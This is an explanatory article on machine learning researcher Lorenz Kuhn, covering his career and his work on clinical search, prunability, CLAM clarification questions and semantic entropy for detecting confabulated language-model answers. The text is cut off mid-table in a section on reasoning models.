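# Lorenz Kuhn: his machine learning research, his Oxford doctorate work with Yarin Gal, and his later career

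## Who is Lorenz Kuhn, and how did he get from Zurich to Oxford and OpenAI?

Lorenz Kuhn is a machine learning researcher. He studied computer science at ETH Zurich, was a doctoral student at the University of Oxford from 2021 to early 2024, and then went to work at OpenAI. His best-known work is semantic entropy, a method for detecting when a language model is making up an answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* in February 2023, while Kuhn was at Oxford. They published a second paper on it with Jannik Kossen in *Nature* in June 2024.

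### Language models and made-up answers

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, with more probable tokens more likely to be picked, so the same question asked twice may get two different answers.

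This procedure doesn't check the answer against the facts, so a model can produce a sentence that reads well but is false, or one that has no basis in the material it was supposed to rely on. Researchers call this hallucination. OATML, Kuhn's former research group at Oxford, includes the *Nature* paper's abstract on its *Lorenz Kuhn* page. The abstract gives invented legal precedents and untrue facts in news articles as examples, and mentions radiology as a field where such errors could cost lives.

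In the same abstract, Kuhn and his co-authors use the narrower term "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Suppose somebody asks a model three times for the birth year of a minor composer and gets 1871, 1884 and 1869. At least two of those answers are wrong, and the year seems to vary at random. If the model instead answered 1871 every time because that mistaken date was common in its training text, the answer would be just as wrong, but it wouldn't be a confabulation because it wouldn't be arbitrary. Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations by measuring how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording.

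### Zurich

The earliest papers on Kuhn's page in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, are two from 2016, both written with Carsten Eickhoff and both about searching for medical information. One is a seven-person ETH Zurich team's report on its entry in a shared test of clinical search systems, which had to find medical articles relevant to a patient's case. So Kuhn was at ETH by 2016, almost certainly as a student. OATML names Eickhoff and Thomas Hofmann, a professor at ETH, as his supervisors for this work, although dblp lists no paper by Kuhn and Hofmann together.

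On his personal page, Kuhn lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from ETH and Imperial College London, followed by a master's in the same subject from ETH. He gives no dates for either degree or for the jobs he held before Oxford. He did research on medical recommendation systems at IBM Research and at ETH, where he worked with Ce Zhang. He was also a data scientist at BCG Gamma, the data science arm of the Boston Consulting Group, and at QantEv, an insurance technology start-up.

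In 2018 Kuhn, Zhang and six others published a paper on using neural networks to assess patients' risk and identify warning symptoms. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Language models are neural networks too.) The subject and the co-author both fit the IBM and ETH research, so the paper probably came out of that work and roughly dates it. Kuhn was also working outside medicine by 2019, when dblp lists a paper he wrote with three co-authors on image segmentation, the task of dividing a picture into the objects it shows.

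Kuhn's link to Oxford was his master's thesis, which he wrote in collaboration with Andreas Krause at ETH and Yarin Gal, his future doctoral supervisor, at Oxford. The thesis was on pruning (removing some of a network's parameters) and generalisation (how well a trained network performs on data it was not trained on) in deep neural networks. A paper on the same subject by Kuhn, Gal and three others appeared in 2021, the year Kuhn joined Gal's group.

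After the thesis, Kuhn worked at Cohere, a company that builds language models, on making large language models faster and more efficient. He places the job "even more recently" than the thesis on a page that already describes him as a doctoral student, so it may have come just before the doctorate or overlapped with its start. It is the first job on his record that involved large language models. His papers up to 2021 are about medical data, images and pruning, while all the papers dblp lists for him from 2022 on are about language models.

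### Oxford

OATML, which stands for Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning, is a research group in the university's computer science department. Gal announced it on his University of Oxford page in October 2018 as a "general ML research group" and has led it since. Its research covers a wide range of subjects. In July 2022, while Kuhn was there, the group reported that one of its senior researchers had released a large open dataset of high-resolution satellite images with outside partners, and that a doctoral student would speak about machine learning in space. In 2021, the group had thirteen papers at the main conference of NeurIPS, one of the field's most important meetings.

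Of Gal's long-standing subjects, uncertainty matters most for Kuhn's story. A neural network ordinarily gives an answer whether or not it has learned anything relevant to the question. Gal did early work in modern Bayesian deep learning, which uses probability theory to estimate how uncertain a network's output is. OATML's *Yarin Gal* page describes tools from this research that can inform users when the tools are "guessing at random". Semantic entropy serves much the same purpose for language models, where the difficulty is that two differently worded answers may mean the same thing.

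The group listed Kuhn's interests as a better theoretical understanding of deep learning and making it "safer and more reliable for real-world use cases". The first continues his master's thesis. The second covers the work he became known for, including CLAM, a 2022 paper on getting language models to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous.

He held a scholarship from the Future of Humanity Institute for his DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute, a research centre at Oxford, in 2005. Its researchers studied humanity's long-term prospects, especially risks that could end or permanently cripple civilisation. Advanced AI was prominent among these risks. The institute closed in April 2024, three months after Kuhn left the university. It did not require his machine learning research to be about such risks, but he was interested in them,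 and the Future of Life Institute's *Lorenz Kuhn* page has a short statement on the subject from his Oxford years.

### Supervisor and co-authors

Gal co-authored all four papers that OATML lists for Kuhn. Gal came to Oxford from Cambridge, where he did his doctorate with Zoubin Ghahramani. For most of Kuhn's time in the group, Gal was an associate professor. Towards the end of that time he also worked for the British government, first as a research director of its Frontier AI Taskforce, where he founded a team on safeguards, and then as director of research at the AI Safety Institute. He is now a full professor of machine learning at Oxford and an expert adviser to the institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

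Sebastian Farquhar worked with Kuhn on CLAM and both semantic entropy papers. He was a graduate student in the group in 2021, the year Kuhn arrived, and later became a senior research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work.) MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, says on its *Sebastian Farquhar* page that he is also still affiliated with OATML as a senior research fellow. He was still on the DeepMind team in the summer of 2026. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI.

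Jannik Kossen joined for the *Nature* paper. He had studied physics at Heidelberg and was a doctoral student from 2020 to 2024 under Gal and Tom Rainforth, who leads a separate machine learning group at Oxford. According to OATML's *Jannik Kossen* page, he researched uncertainty and the efficient use of data in vision and language models, interned at DeepMind, and was a student researcher at Google. He left on 3 November 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *Jannik Kossen* page. Neither page names a later employer, though he co-wrote a September 2025 post on the group's blog.

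Kuhn is listed first on the 2023 semantic entropy paper, ahead of Gal and Farquhar, but third on the follow-up in *Nature*, after Farquhar and Kossen and before Gal. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior researcher, so Kuhn probably led the original paper and had a smaller part in the second. He had left Oxford by the time the second paper appeared. When OATML announced it on 19 June 2024, the group described Kuhn as an alumnus and the other three authors as members.

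### Did he complete the doctorate?

The public record doesn't establish whether Kuhn completed his doctorate. The University of Oxford's *Lorenz Kuhn* page lists him as a doctoral student with a leaving date of 16 January 2024, which shows only when his time in the department ended. OATML lists "PhD (2021—2024)" under his name and says he "was a DPhil student". Neither mentions a thesis or the award of a degree. The OATML entry may mean that he completed the PhD, but it can be read at least as easily as giving his period of study, and the group uses the same wording for Kossen.

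Kuhn was a doctoral student at Oxford from 2021 to January 2024, but those dates don't show whether he finished his doctorate. He was there for just over three years at most, and an Oxford DPhil usually takes three or four.

### OpenAI

Kuhn's next known employer is OpenAI, which lists him among the core contributors to the research behind o1, its first reasoning model. The company trained this language model, by rewarding good results, to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The list has no joining dates, and his personal page still has him at Oxford. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so he most likely joined between January and September of that year, and fairly early in that period if his part in the work was substantial.

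He continued to work on the company's reasoning research into the following year. dblp lists him as an author of a 2025 paper on competitive programming with several of the people who had worked on o1, and OpenAI (2025) listed him as a contributor when it announced two further reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. There is no known report of a move to another employer since then, but a contributor list is evidence only for the period of the work it credits, so this one doesn't establish where he works in late 2026.

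## What did he research apart from semantic entropy?

Apart from semantic entropy and his later work at OpenAI, Kuhn has published on medical text, image segmentation, pruning and ambiguous questions.

### Searching the medical literature

A doctor can search for relevant articles by using a patient's notes as the query, but notes also record what the patient does not have. If they contain "She denies smoking", a search engine that matches words will favour articles about smokers. In *Implicit Negative Feedback in Clinical Information Retrieval*, Kuhn and Eickhoff (2016) measured how much this harms search results and tried two remedies.

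One method for handling negated terms in a doctor's query was score combination. The search engine scores each article separately on those terms and combines this with its main score, using an adjustable weight, so that a match on something the doctor has ruled out counts for less. The other method, negation tagging, finds negated words and relabels them in both the query and the articles. "No diabetes" becomes a single term, distinct from "diabetes", and matches articles that also rule diabetes out.

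Kuhn and Eickhoff tested the remedies on 60 case reports from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. For the 32 reports with negations, the share of relevant articles among the top ten results rose from 0.309 to 0.331, which closed 65% of the gap to the reports without negations. The absolute gain was small, from 99 to 106 relevant articles out of 320, and other metrics barely changed. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because they tuned a weight on the same top-ten measure and describe no test on separate cases.

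Kuhn's ETH team reused the idea in its 2016 TREC entry, *ETH Zurich at TREC Clinical Decision Support 2016* (Greuter, Junker and colleagues, 2016). The team tagged negations and added the untagged words back to the query at a reduced weight. It did this in all five runs, so the results don't isolate the effect. The system as a whole found more relevant articles from doctors' raw notes than from longer descriptions people had written of the same cases, which was encouraging because the notes are much messier.

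### Patient risk and image segmentation

At IBM Research, Kuhn worked on part of a triage system that uses a patient's symptoms to recommend where and how soon to seek care. *Patient Risk Assessment and Warning Symptom Detection Using Deep Attention-Based Neural Networks* (Girardi, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on 600,000 doctors' notes in German. The network sorted cases into urgent care, non-urgent doctor visits and telephone advice, and the team compared its choices with medical professionals' recommendations.

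The network's precision, the share of its recommendations that were correct, was 79% with the full notes and 66% with only a list of symptoms and diseases extracted from them. Excluding the roughly 30% of cases where the network was least confident raised these figures to 85% and 75%. Three existing designs did about as well, but the new one also scored how much each symptom contributed to the recommendation, so that doctors could see why the system classified a case as urgent.

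To check the scores, Girardi and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring symptom from each list. The share of urgent cases the network recognised fell from 68% to 61%, but only to 66% when they deleted a random symptom instead, so the scores do seem to pick out symptoms that affect the result. Even with the full notes, the network missed about a fifth of urgent cases, which is a lot for a system meant to catch emergencies.

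Many networks for image segmentation, the subject of the 2019 paper, use dilated convolutions, filters that sample pixels at intervals. This covers a large area cheaply but skips the pixels in between. Ziegler, Fritsche and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Smoothing of Dilated Convolutions for Image Segmentation*, blurred the input first, so that each sampled pixel carried some information about its neighbours. (Kuhn was the third author.)

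On a standard benchmark, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 72.0% to 72.7% or 72.9%, depending on the type of blur. Two earlier remedies reached 72.5% and 73.0%, but they added 25% and 14% to the training time, while the blurs added 4–6%. Ziegler and colleagues were able to run each method only once, so the differences in accuracy may be partly chance, but the saving in time is more convincing.

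### Prunability

Large neural networks usually do well on new data, and larger ones often do better than smaller ones, even though they often have far more parameters than training examples. Classical theory predicts that such networks will fit the quirks of their training data and do badly on new data. Researchers often measure generalisation by the generalisation gap, which is the error rate on new data minus the error rate on the training data. They have proposed dozens of quantities that might predict this gap from the trained network and its training data alone.

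Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one based on pruning. Kuhn and Clare Lyle, who was in Gal's group, contributed equally to the paper, and their co-authors were Aidan Gomez, Jonas Rothfuss and Gal. Here, pruning means setting some of the parameters, or weights, to zero. Prunability is the smallest fraction of the weights that one can keep without raising the training loss by more than 10%. (The training loss is the quantity that training reduces. It is low when the network gives high probability to the right answers on the training data.)

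To compute a network's prunability, the procedure first zeroes the 98% of weights closest to zero and measures the training loss. If the loss has risen by more than 10%, it restores a few weights and tries again, without retraining the network, until the loss is within the limit. Somewhat confusingly, a low prunability means that a network can lose most of its weights. Kuhn and colleagues predicted that such networks would generalise better.

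The measure is based on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations tend to hold up better. A network's parameter count is a poor measure of its simplicity, because the count rises with size while the error on new data often falls. Counting only the weights that survive pruning has the same problem. Suppose pruning leaves 300,000 of one network's million weights and 800,000 of a wider network's four million. The wider network keeps more weights but a smaller fraction of them, 20% against 30%, so it counts as simpler if we use the fraction. In image networks of increasing width, Kuhn and colleagues found that the number of surviving weights went up while the surviving fraction and the error on new data both went down.

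They also gave a theoretical reason to expect a link, a PAC-Bayes bound. Bounds of this type put a ceiling on the average generalisation gap of a network with random changes to its weights. Here it is:

$$\text{average gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1-r}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \log\frac{m}{\delta} + \log c}{2(m-1)}}$$

Here, r is the fraction of weights removed, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, m is the number of training examples, c is the number of values of r that the procedure tries, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. As r increases, the first term shrinks and the bound gets lower.

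This doesn't prove that prunable networks generalise better, because a network with a lower bound on its generalisation gap can still have a larger gap. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is also vacuous for many large networks, where it exceeds the maximum possible gap of 100%. And it applies to networks that lose weights at random and have noise added to the rest, whereas the main version of prunability removes the smallest weights and adds no noise. They offered the bound as motivation and relied on experiments for evidence.

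For the main experiment, Kuhn and his co-authors trained 324 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, varying the networks' size and several training settings. They ranked the networks by prunability and by generalisation gap, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The result was 0.65, meaning the rankings agreed on about 82% of pairs.

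Kuhn and colleagues also tried the measures on a harder test, double descent. In some settings, the loss on new data falls, rises, then falls again as networks get wider. A measure that only rises or only falls with width can't match that pattern. The researchers tested two types of network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and compared each measure with the loss on new data.

| Measure (Kendall's tau) | CIFAR-10 | Double descent, plain convolutional networks | Double descent, ResNet18 |
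|---|---|---|---|
| Prunability | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Robustness to random changes in the weights | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Speed of learning (sum of training losses) | 0.71 | −0.29 | −0.47 |
| Margins | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Margins, which measure how far the training examples lie from the point where the network's answer would change, did better than prunability in two of the three settings, but they take much more computation. Speed of learning was slightly better than prunability on CIFAR-10 but failed badly on double descent. Prunability was the only one of the four measures that did reasonably well throughout. But it clearly won on the plain convolutional networks only when Kuhn and colleagues used the loss. When they used the error rate instead, margins scored 0.43 and prunability 0.13.

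The overall correlation of 0.65 also looks less impressive when broken down by setting. Tau was 0.70 when only the dropout rate varied, but 0.23 for depth, 0.16 for width and about zero for the other two settings. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so networks trained with more of it would plausibly tolerate pruning better. Much of the overall correlation probably comes from dropout, and the same seems to be true of margins and speed of learning. The fraction was supposed to succeed on width, and its correlation there did have the right sign, while the number of surviving weights had the wrong one (−0.09), though neither correlation was strong.

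Later work weakens the idea that pruned networks generalise well because they are smaller. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) reports that networks given the retraining normally done after pruning, but with no weights removed, generalised about as well as networks pruned to a range of sizes. This doesn't refute prunability, which involves no retraining.

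*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) shows that small changes to training can greatly alter such measures. In one case, reducing only the learning rate, a training setting, from 0.01 to 0.001 hardly affected a network's error but raised a popular measure based on the size of the weights from about 0.1 to more than 100,000. Prunability isn't among the paper's main examples, but it is also computed from the trained network and would need the same check.

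Combining measures may work better. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired measures of sharpness (how much the loss rises when the weights change a little) with measures of complexity. Well-chosen pairs predicted generalisation well in most settings, although some failures remained. They did not include prunability. Kuhn and colleagues had found that prunability overlapped most with robustness to random changes, a sharpness measure, so it is probably best seen as one useful clue to generalisation among several.

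### CLAM

Somebody who asks "When did he land on the moon?" has a particular astronaut in mind, but a language model has no way of knowing which. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, found that the models of the time almost never asked. They simply picked an interpretation and answered. CLAM, short for "clarify if ambiguous", adds a check before the answer. It has three steps, and none of them requires any further training:

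1. **Detect.** The model gets a few sample questions, each marked as ambiguous or not, followed by the user's question. CLAM then reads off the probability that the model's next token will be "True", meaning that the question is ambiguous.
2. **Ask.** If the question seems ambiguous, CLAM adds a line stating that a clarifying question is necessary, and the model writes one. Otherwise the model answers straight away.
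3. **Answer.** Once the user has replied, the model answers the original question with the whole exchange in front of it.

Testing this with people would have been slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so Kuhn and colleagues had a second language model play the user. They took 200 trivia questions and made an ambiguous version of each, usually by replacing a name with a pronoun or a specific phrase with a vaguer one. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" The model under test received only the ambiguous question, but the simulated user had the original in its prompt and could supply the name when asked who "she" was.

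The main results are for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. On the full set of clear and ambiguous questions, it scored 34% when it answered directly and 54% with CLAM. A prompt telling it to ask for clarification when necessary raised the score to only 37.5%. In these scores, a correct answer to a clear question counts for only 0.8 if the model asked for clarification first.

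The penalty strongly affects the comparison with a model that asked for clarification every time, which scored 48% with the penalty and 53.5% without it. CLAM scored just under 55% without it. Almost all of the gain in correct answers therefore comes from asking, and the main benefit of detecting ambiguity is that users face fewer unnecessary questions. The value of that benefit depends on the size of the penalty. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged that 0.8 was arbitrary, but CLAM came out ahead at every value they tried.

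They also checked the individual steps by hand. On the trivia questions, the model asked a suitable clarifying question 84% of the time, and the simulated user gave the right information 99% of the time. On another dataset, where one name could refer to two different things, the simulated user succeeded only 68% of the time because its reply sometimes fitted both.

The trivia test is also easier than real use. Each ambiguous question lacked exactly one piece of information, and the sample questions in the prompt were ambiguous in the same way as the test questions. The simulated user always had a clear intent, which real users often lack. CLAM stopped after one round of clarification, although the paper suggests that the process could repeat.

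According to the paper, models could detect ambiguity when prompted to look for it but didn't act on it by themselves, perhaps because their training data contained few conversations with clarifying questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found the same thing in ten later models, the strongest of which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear questions. When simply asked to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers too heavily.

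Researchers are still working on the problem, and *What Is a Clarification?* (October 2026), a paper on measuring ambiguity, cites CLAM. Models seem to do worse in longer conversations. In the *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tests, most models handled the first turn reasonably well but became too quick to answer as the conversation went on. Reasoning models were not consistently better than others.

More recent models ask clarifying questions more often in some settings. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were given office tasks with missing information and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 used the tool at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These tasks are too different from trivia questions to compare the results directly with the earlier ones. But the spread between three fairly capable models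 suggests that how a company trains its model matters at least as much as whether the model can spot the ambiguity.

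## How does semantic entropy detect made-up answers, and how well does it work?

A language model asked several times for the capital of France may answer "Paris" on some tries and "It's Paris" on others. The model splits its probability between the two phrasings, so a measure based only on the words would rate it as uncertain, even though only the wording is uncertain. If the answers were "Paris" and "Rome", the uncertainty would be about the fact.

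Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Researchers were already using the entropy of a model's possible answers to measure its uncertainty, but they treated each different wording as a separate outcome. In the 2023 paper *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn and colleagues instead treated each different meaning as an outcome.

### How the method works

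First, the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A second, much smaller language model then sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Finally, the method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy of the totals:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Here, x is the question, c is one of the meanings, and p(c | x) is the probability that the model gives any answer with that meaning. The logarithm is natural.

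In the paper's example, the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If these count as three outcomes, the entropy is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.4 log 0.4 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.94. Merging the first two leaves two meanings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", there would be nothing to merge and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

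The grouping was the new part. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. The small model that checks this is a version of DeBERTa trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. It receives the question along with each answer, because "Paris" alone implies nothing. To save time, the procedure compares each new answer only with the first answer in each existing group.

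The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer gets a low probability just for being long. Kuhn and colleagues corrected for this in some of their tests by averaging over the tokens.

### The 2023 tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of openly available language models, using about 8,000 questions from each of two collections. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, which the models had to answer from memory. CoQA contains passages, each with a series of questions about it. The largest OPT model in the tests, with 30 billion parameters, answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions correctly.

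They used a standard score called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect measure scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Measure (AUROC, 30-billion-parameter model) | TriviaQA | CoQA |
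|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary entropy, corrected for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of different meanings among ten answers | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy scored highest on both TriviaQA and CoQA, but its lead over ordinary entropy was small. On CoQA, the lead almost disappeared (0.675 against 0.673) when an answer had to match the reference answer exactly to count as correct. The usual rule required only enough overlap in wording, and its results matched human marking on 96% of a sample from TriviaQA and 89% of one from CoQA.

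Semantic entropy beat another method, p(True), by a much wider margin. In p(True), the model sees several of its own answers and then judges whether a proposed one is true. Kuhn and colleagues ran p(True) with smaller models and fewer examples in the prompt than its inventors had used, so the comparison probably overstates semantic entropy's advantage.

The method works because the model's answers tend to vary more in meaning when it gets a question wrong, as the last row shows. On TriviaQA, its ten answers had an average of 3.9 different meanings when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. On CoQA, where the model can consult a passage, the averages were 1.8 when it was wrong and 1.3 when it was right.

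Kuhn and colleagues tested models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy's advantage grew with model size. On CoQA, it performed clearly better only with the larger models. Its lead over length-corrected entropy also grew with the number of sampled answers, because larger samples contain more answers with the same meaning that can be grouped together, but sampling more than ten made little difference.

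The amount of randomness also affected the results, which were best at a moderate "temperature" of 0.5. With too little randomness, the answers hardly varied, and with too much, they got worse.

Kuhn and his colleagues checked the grouping by labelling 300 samples from each dataset by hand. It was accurate 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (the paper's appendix has 95.3%). But at a temperature of 1.5, many of the answers were nonsense and the accuracy of the grouping fell to 61%. Ordinary entropy did better than semantic entropy on CoQA at high temperatures.

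### What the *Nature* paper added

The 2024 paper tested newer models, including GPT-4, LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, and added questions on mathematics and biology. The models answered in whole sentences, which the OPT models had struggled to do, according to OATML's blog post on the paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The post also reports that subtle bugs in the earlier code had made the 2023 results "much worse than they would have been otherwise".

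The new paper changed how the method estimates entropy from a sample. In 2023, it took the logarithm of each group's probability and averaged these with equal weight. The *Nature* version weights each group by its probability:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i \quad\longrightarrow\quad -\frac{1}{\sum p_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i$$

OATML found that this worked much better, although in theory both versions should have the same expected value. The Paris example suggests why. With groups at 0.9 and 0.1, the new formula gives the true entropy, 0.33. The old formula gives 1.20 because it counts the unlikely "London" as much as "Paris". The two would agree on average if the old formula counted a group once for every answer in it, but as written in the 2023 paper, it counts each group only once.

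Another addition was a "discrete" version for models whose token probabilities users can't see. It uses the share of answers in each group as that group's probability. If eight answers out of ten mean Paris and two mean London, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50.

The paper also extended the method to longer texts, such as biographies, by checking claims individually. A biography contains so many facts that two versions will almost never mean exactly the same thing. The procedure extracts each claim and has a language model write questions that the claim could answer. For a claim that a composer was born in 1871, the question might be "When was the composer born?" The model then answers each question several times from scratch, and disagreement among the answers marks the claim as doubtful.

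Besides AUROC, the paper measured how much a model's accuracy improves when it declines to answer the questions it is least certain about. OATML reports that semantic entropy beat all the alternatives on both measures across a range of models and question sets. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* reports an improvement of about 10 percent in telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

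Kuhn is listed as the third author, but the University of Oxford announced that he, Farquhar and Kossen "share lead authorship", so he may have contributed as much as they did.

### Mistakes that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero and the method rates the answer as safe. Farquhar acknowledged this in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), adding that the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic". OATML says the method won't catch false facts or bad reasoning that the model learned in training, training that doesn't carry over to a new setting, or deliberate deception. The group defends the method by arguing that confabulations alone are a large share of errors, and that different mechanisms need different solutions.

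This defence is fair as long as confabulations remain a large share of errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that the share shrinks as models grow. They used Kuhn's test of shared meaning and counted an error as consistent if fifteen sampled answers all meant the same as the model's most likely answer. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more.

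Tan and colleagues then measured how well semantic entropy detected each type of error in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36–0.54 on consistent ones. The low scores on consistent errors were nearly inevitable, since they had selected errors on which the answers agreed. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little, which makes them look more doubtful than the repeated mistakes. The finding about model size is more serious, because it means that semantic entropy can catch a smaller share of larger models' errors.

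A second model can help detect consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read the answer, and trained a small classifier to predict from that model's internal activity whether the answer was wrong. When the training and test questions came from the same collection, classifiers that used only the original model's activity scored 0.75–0.86 on consistent errors, and adding the second model raised this to 0.81–0.93. Unlike semantic entropy, these classifiers must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

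Other researchers have tried to get more information from the original model. *Semantic Energy* (2025) replaces the probabilities with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so a token with a low raw score can still get a high probability if the alternatives score even lower. In cases where semantic entropy showed high confidence, the new measure improved AUROC by more than 13% on average. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead trains the model further to make its answers more varied.

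### The cost of asking again

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, say the method takes five to ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer, because it needs five to ten answers. OATML estimates about ten times, including the comparisons between answers. Gal responded in the University of Oxford announcement that answers are cheap and that this is "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher formerly at Oxford, also told Scientific American that the extra sampling was worthwhile. It is easier to justify for a medical question than for a service that answers millions of casual ones.

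Kossen and colleagues, including Gal but not Kuhn, looked for a way to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. They used hidden states, the long lists of numbers a language model computes while processing text. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of many questions, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict that label from the hidden states of a single answer. Training doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, so it adds almost no computation.

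The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did almost as well using hidden states from before the model began to answer, so a system could decline a question without generating anything. Some of the highest scores came from a set of biomedical questions, many of them yes-or-no. Answers to yes-or-no questions have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising the type of question.

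Another test provides further evidence that the probes detect real uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Adding the passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, even though it had not been trained on any questions with passages.

The obvious alternative for detecting wrong answers is a probe trained directly on whether answers are correct. Semantic entropy probes did about as well as such probes on familiar kinds of questions and better on new kinds, by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC depending on the model. They still did worse than full semantic entropy, and they require access to the model's hidden states, which outside users of most commercial models don't have.

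### One language model checking another

Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Australia, objected to using a language model to evaluate the method. In a commentary published alongside the *Nature* paper, she wrote that this "does seem circular, and might be biased", according to Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?* One language model answers the questions, another groups the answers, and a third marks them right or wrong to test the method.

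OATML reasonably defends the grouping on the grounds that judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is usually much easier than answering the question. A model that can't give a composer's birth year can still classify 1871 and 1884 as different answers. But the grouping sometimes goes wrong. In one case, it put "brain" and "central nervous system" together, although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames. In another, it separated answers with a full date from those with only the year, so the method rated the model as uncertain. OATML advises anyone who wants to use the method to check real examples from their own application first.

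The marking can also go wrong if the marker and the model under test make the same mistake. The marker will then accept a wrong answer, and the test will credit semantic entropy for rating it as safe. The 2023 paper eases this worry somewhat, because it marked answers by their overlap with a reference answer and still found that semantic entropy beat the alternatives. Its margins were smaller, so it supports the basic finding more strongly than it supports the size of the later improvement.

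### Reasoning models

Repeated sampling takes much more computation with reasoning models, because each new answer comes with its own long chain of reasoning. It might also be less informative, because a model may generate and discard several possible answers within one chain. Some of its uncertainty would then never show up as disagreement between final answers.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested self-consistency, a close relative of semantic entropy that measures the share of sampled answers agreeing with the most common one. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) recommends it as a substitute that needs less computation and avoids the grouping step. Self-consistency ignores how the remaining answers divide, whereas semantic entropy is higher if they all differ. The test used multiple-choice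 and numerical questions, where answers differ little or not at all in wording, so the results probably give a fair idea of how semantic entropy would do on them.

Del and colleagues ran three mid-sized open models on 17 sets of questions. They compared self-consistency with stated confidence, where the model rates how sure it is on a numerical scale, and with the average of the two.

| AUROC | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
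|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
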